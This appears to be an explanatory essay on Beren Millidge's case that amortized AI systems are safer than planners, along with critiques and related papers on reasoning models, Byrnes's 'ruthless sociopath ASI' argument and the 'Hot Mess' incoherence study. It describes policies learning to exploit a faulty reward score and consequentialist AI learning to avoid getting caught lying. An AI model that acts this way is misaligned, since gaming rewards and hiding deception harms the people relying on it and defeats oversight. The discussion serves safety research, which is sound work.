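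Image classifiers, language models and most reinforcement-learning agents use a learned function to produce their outputs. Planning works very well in board games, but it is difficult when there are many possible actions, chance plays a large part, or the system sees only some of the situation. Millidge suspects that no clever algorithm will remove this difficulty, so he expects developers to keep choosing amortization.

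His example of staying close to the data is a request for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to align AI. A language model trained on the internet of 2022 has learned which texts are likely to appear there. That data doesn't include the textbook, but it does include people's guesses about what such a book might say. A better model of the data would produce more convincing guesses, but not necessarily more accurate ones.

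With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer would find the best solution to its problem, while an amortized optimizer would learn exactly how probable each solution is, given its data. If the data give almost no probability to dangerous actions, a better fit makes the system safer. The main remaining risk is misgeneralization, in which the network wrongly gives a dangerous action a high probability in an unfamiliar situation. Millidge expected generalization to improve predictably with scale, without sudden jumps in ability.

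The builders of an unbounded planner can control only its reward function, so they have to get that right. With an amortized system, they can also choose its training examples, and Millidge thought such a system might learn a fuzzy but usable notion of human values from them.

### His own doubts

Millidge thought the most likely design for a machine with general human abilities was a hybrid, mostly amortized with some planning, though he called himself highly uncertain. According to the psychological research he summarizes, people also work this way, acting out of habit when a task is familiar or their attention is elsewhere, and planning when a task is new and they have the energy.

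He also acknowledged that training might produce a direct optimizer inside the network, and then we would overestimate how safe the network is. He thought a powerful one was unlikely to fit into a single forward pass, which has a fixed length and can't easily branch. It could form more easily across many passes, especially if the model has a scratch-pad. He already regarded step-by-step reasoning in language models as a very basic form of planning.

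### Policies that make their own data

One reader questioned the claim that more computation only improves a policy's fit to its data. In reinforcement learning, extra computation mostly provides more experience. With unlimited experience, the policy's data would cover every outcome its exploration can reach, including the bad ones a planner would find. Removing those bad outcomes from the data might be as hard as keeping a planner from pursuing them.

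Suppose a firm has records of 10,000 delivery rounds, and in one of them the driver left the van at the depot. A policy that imitates the records perfectly will leave the van at the depot on 0.01% of rounds, however much computation goes into training it. If the same policy is then trained on a faulty score that penalizes only driving time, it will at first leave the van about once in 10,000 attempts. Each time it does, it gets the best possible score, so training makes the behavior more frequent, and perfect training would raise the rate to 100%. The policy is amortized in both cases, so the difference comes from the training objective.

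So the third step of the argument is right about imitation but wrong about reward training on a faulty score. This result fits Millidge's description of reinforcement learning, in which amortized agents repeat and generalize behavior that led to reward in the past rather than aiming at reward when they run. Such an agent can still park the van out of habit, which harms the customers as much as planning to park it would.

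The objection has limits too. The policy has to find the exploit by chance, which can take a very long time, and something has to score every attempt. In comments on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as beren, Millidge points out that the rules of chess score games perfectly, so a chess program can learn from unlimited games. Mathematics is becoming similar, because companies now run reinforcement learning with Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. For most real tasks, people ultimately have to judge the results, and their time costs more than the computation. A reward model is a cheaper substitute, but a policy can find answers that get a high score from the model and that a person would reject. Unlimited data are therefore easiest to get where the score is reliable, and a company that wants a lot of data for other tasks has to rely on a score that the policy can exploit.

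### Search within a pass and across many

Several readers thought Millidge was too confident that a single forward pass can't contain a direct optimizer. One wrote that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that the space of feed-forward networks is large. Another argued that language models imitate goal-directed people so well that something close to search probably happens in each pass. A third replied that training could equally have produced rules of thumb that look goal-directed but involve no search. The results for chess and Sokoban networks don't settle the question for language models.

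Amortization matters less to this question than it did in 2022, because reasoning models now search across many forward passes. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) explains how this search can arise from training that involves no planner. It treats each step of thinking as an action that changes only the agent's internal state. Reward strengthens these steps if they lead to a better final action, which requires the starting policy to already have useful skills that the steps can trigger. Imitation supplies these skills, which are the parts of a planner, and reward teaches the model when to use them. For instance, writing that it will now check a sum helps a model only if it has already learned from text how to check one.

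In another comment, Millidge suggests that there might be a limit to how much planning can change a policy's behavior, though he had not worked through the details. He bases this on a monograph by Bertsekas, which treats tree search as a single step of Newton's method from the policy towards optimal play. Newton's method solves an equation by repeatedly improving a guess, and a single step can leave a poor guess far from the solution. For y² = 2, it replaces the guess y with (y + 2/y)/2. One step takes a guess of 1.5 to 1.417, close to the true 1.414, but takes a guess of 10 only to 5.1.

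If such a limit exists, it applies to search added after training. A system that trains on the results of its own search, as AlphaZero does, repeats the step, and in the example five steps from 10 are enough to reach 1.4145. Millidge seems to agree that this is the case to worry about. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would probably develop towards combinations like AlphaGo, and that most of the danger lay there rather than in scaling up pure generative models.

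### Planners or creatures of habit

Researchers have only begun to test how much today's agents plan. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) proposes watching what an agent does after an error. An agent that repeats the failed call is acting out of habit, while one that works out what kind of error occurred and changes its strategy is behaving like a planner. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) asks whether agents follow the approach they announce or fall back to reacting one step at a time. Most existing evaluations can't show this because they record only whether the task succeeded.

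Millidge describes spending a weekend using the model Sol to work on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Each time the model stopped, he told it to continue. It repeatedly restated the problem in a way that seemed promising, claimed some results and then restated it again. After a day, he suspected that it was going in circles. He doesn't doubt that current models can make new mathematical progress, but he thinks they are bad at recognizing when their apparent progress isn't real. This is one person's experience with one problem, and an agent that plans can also go in circles, as people do.

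### Is the difference one of kind?

Another critic thought Millidge was wrong to treat current networks' poor generalization far from their data as a property of amortized optimization itself. The critic wrote that any behavior can be described as modelling a distribution, so fitting that description doesn't make a system harmless. The critic added that better data don't solve the problem, because a dataset that showed exactly how a superintelligence should behave would already contain the solution. Someone replied that the example of the textbook from 2100 shows a real restriction.

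Training on a fixed collection of texts does restrict what a network can learn, but the restriction comes from the texts rather than from amortization. A network trained on proofs that Lean has checked is just as amortized, and it can learn to write proofs that no person has written. What a system learns to do depends on its training signal, because amortization describes only when the system does its computation.

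*Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), a summary of the essay, treats direct and amortized optimization as two ends of a spectrum. In the discussion below it, a reader asked where an amortized optimizer would fall between a maximizer and a quantilizer. A quantilizer is a proposed safer design that picks at random from the best few percent of the actions a trusted source might take. The reply was that amortization is a separate dimension from that one. A learned policy can look like a maximizer in familiar situations and do something unrelated to the objective in others. Such a policy is a poor substitute for a quantilizer, whose safety comes from a known limit on how far it strays from the trusted source.

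Someone else asked why Millidge expected misgeneralization to be predictable. Scaling laws describe performance on data like the training data, and nobody can list every way a new situation might differ. Mészáros and colleagues' chess network almost never matched Stockfish on artificial positions, and this failure could not be predicted from its score on ordinary ones.

### Whether imitation can lead to superintelligence

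Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, largely accepts Millidge's account of today's language models but argues that it can't stay true. An AI could not found companies or invent new sciences by chance, and Byrnes sees only two ways for it to find the right actions. One is imitating skilled people, which he thinks explains almost all of current models' abilities and why they aren't ruthless. The other is consequentialism, which means wanting certain outcomes and searching for actions that bring them about. Byrnes argues that consequentialist algorithms are ruthless by default. For example, one taught that lying is bad would learn to avoid getting caught lying.

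Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed box with a simulated world. Humans in a comparable position went from the Stone Age to modern industry. To do the same, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up. He argues that they would have to select ideas by what those ideas achieve, and that over the centuries this would dilute the influence of the human text until consequentialism determined everything.

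One commenter objected that people are consequentialists too, and their social instincts usually keep them from being ruthless. A model that imitated people well enough might therefore imitate both how they invent things and their restraint. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate Joe before and after a month of studying category theory, but not the learning in between, at least for a subject missing from its data. They disagree about whether a network can learn how people learn from records of their learning. Researchers could test this by training a model on records of people learning many subjects, then giving it a subject absent from those records.

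The same commenter noted that reinforcement learning is a growing share of training, so papers that credit most abilities to imitation may soon be out of date. This shift weakens Byrnes's account of current models, but if his account of consequentialism is right, it also brings dangerous optimization closer.

Millidge is more hopeful about values. In 2025 he wrote that models like Claude Opus could already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral situations, and that he would rather have a being with Claude Opus's morality rule the world than a randomly chosen human. He agrees that people will build AI that pursues long-term goals, but he expects them to use it only where they need it, because planning far ahead takes more computation and is harder to train. If he is right, most systems will pose little danger of this kind, though a few capable long-term planners could still be enough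 to cause the outcome Byrnes fears.

### Worse than perfect and better than people

Games suggest that a large amortization gap gives little assurance that a system will be easy to stop, because a policy can fall well short of the best plan and still beat strong human players. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was far weaker than the full program but nearly as strong as the program that had beaten the European champion. The largest searchless chess network of Ruoss and colleagues was also well behind Stockfish, but its blitz rating against humans on Lichess implies that a person rated 2400 there would score only about 5 points in 100 games against it.

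Nobody knows how strong perfect play is in chess or Go, so nobody knows how far either network falls short of it. How far people fall short matters more for safety. If people are 1,000 Elo points below perfect play and a network is 400 below, the network scores 97% against them.

A system that beats people on average can still lose, as KataGo did to a person who knew its weakness. Games also have exact scores and unlimited practice, which most real-world tasks lack. Small errors add up over a long plan. A system that gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time completes all of them in 61% of attempts, and at 95% per step it completes them in 8%. These failures protect people much less if the system can notice a mistake and try again, so the amortization gap protects people best against long plans in which a single error is final.

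### Harm without a maximizer

A capable system can also do damage by mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail consistently, as a system pursuing the wrong goal would, or erratically. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Both have a mean squared error of 4. Hägele and colleagues define a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance, so the first model has an incoherence of 0 and the second has an incoherence of 1.

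Researchers tested reasoning models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming and safety tests. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became, while the effect of model size varied between experiments. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a simple optimizer that lowers a function's value step by step. Larger transformers reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look less like the pursuit of an alien goal and more like industrial accidents, such as an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down.

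*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that incoherence in this sense measures the mix of bias and variance in a model's errors, not how large the errors are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly incoherent but almost never wrong, and a rock is perfectly coherent. The critique also disputes an argument that true optimizers are extremely rare among all possible dynamical systems, the broad class to which language models belong. Systems that write grammatical English are also extremely rare in that class, yet training routinely produces them. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence, and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. These objections don't refute the finding about longer reasoning,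 but that finding doesn't show that a stronger model would be harmless.

In the discussion of that critique, one commenter argued that a lack of coherence wouldn't make a more capable AI safe. Google, for example, is probably less coherent than when it had ten employees, but it is much more powerful. A roundworm may be more coherent than a human, but orcas starting a civilization would still be better off with roundworms as neighbors than with humans.

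A policy that isn't maximizing anything can still be dangerous if its errors are consistent. Copies of a network have the same parameters, so they fail on the same inputs. Suppose 1,000 machines run copies of one policy. If each machine made independent errors on 1% of days, about ten would fail on a typical day and the other 990 would keep working. If the policy instead always failed in one kind of weather, which occurs on 1% of days, the average error rate would be the same, but all 1,000 machines would fail together.
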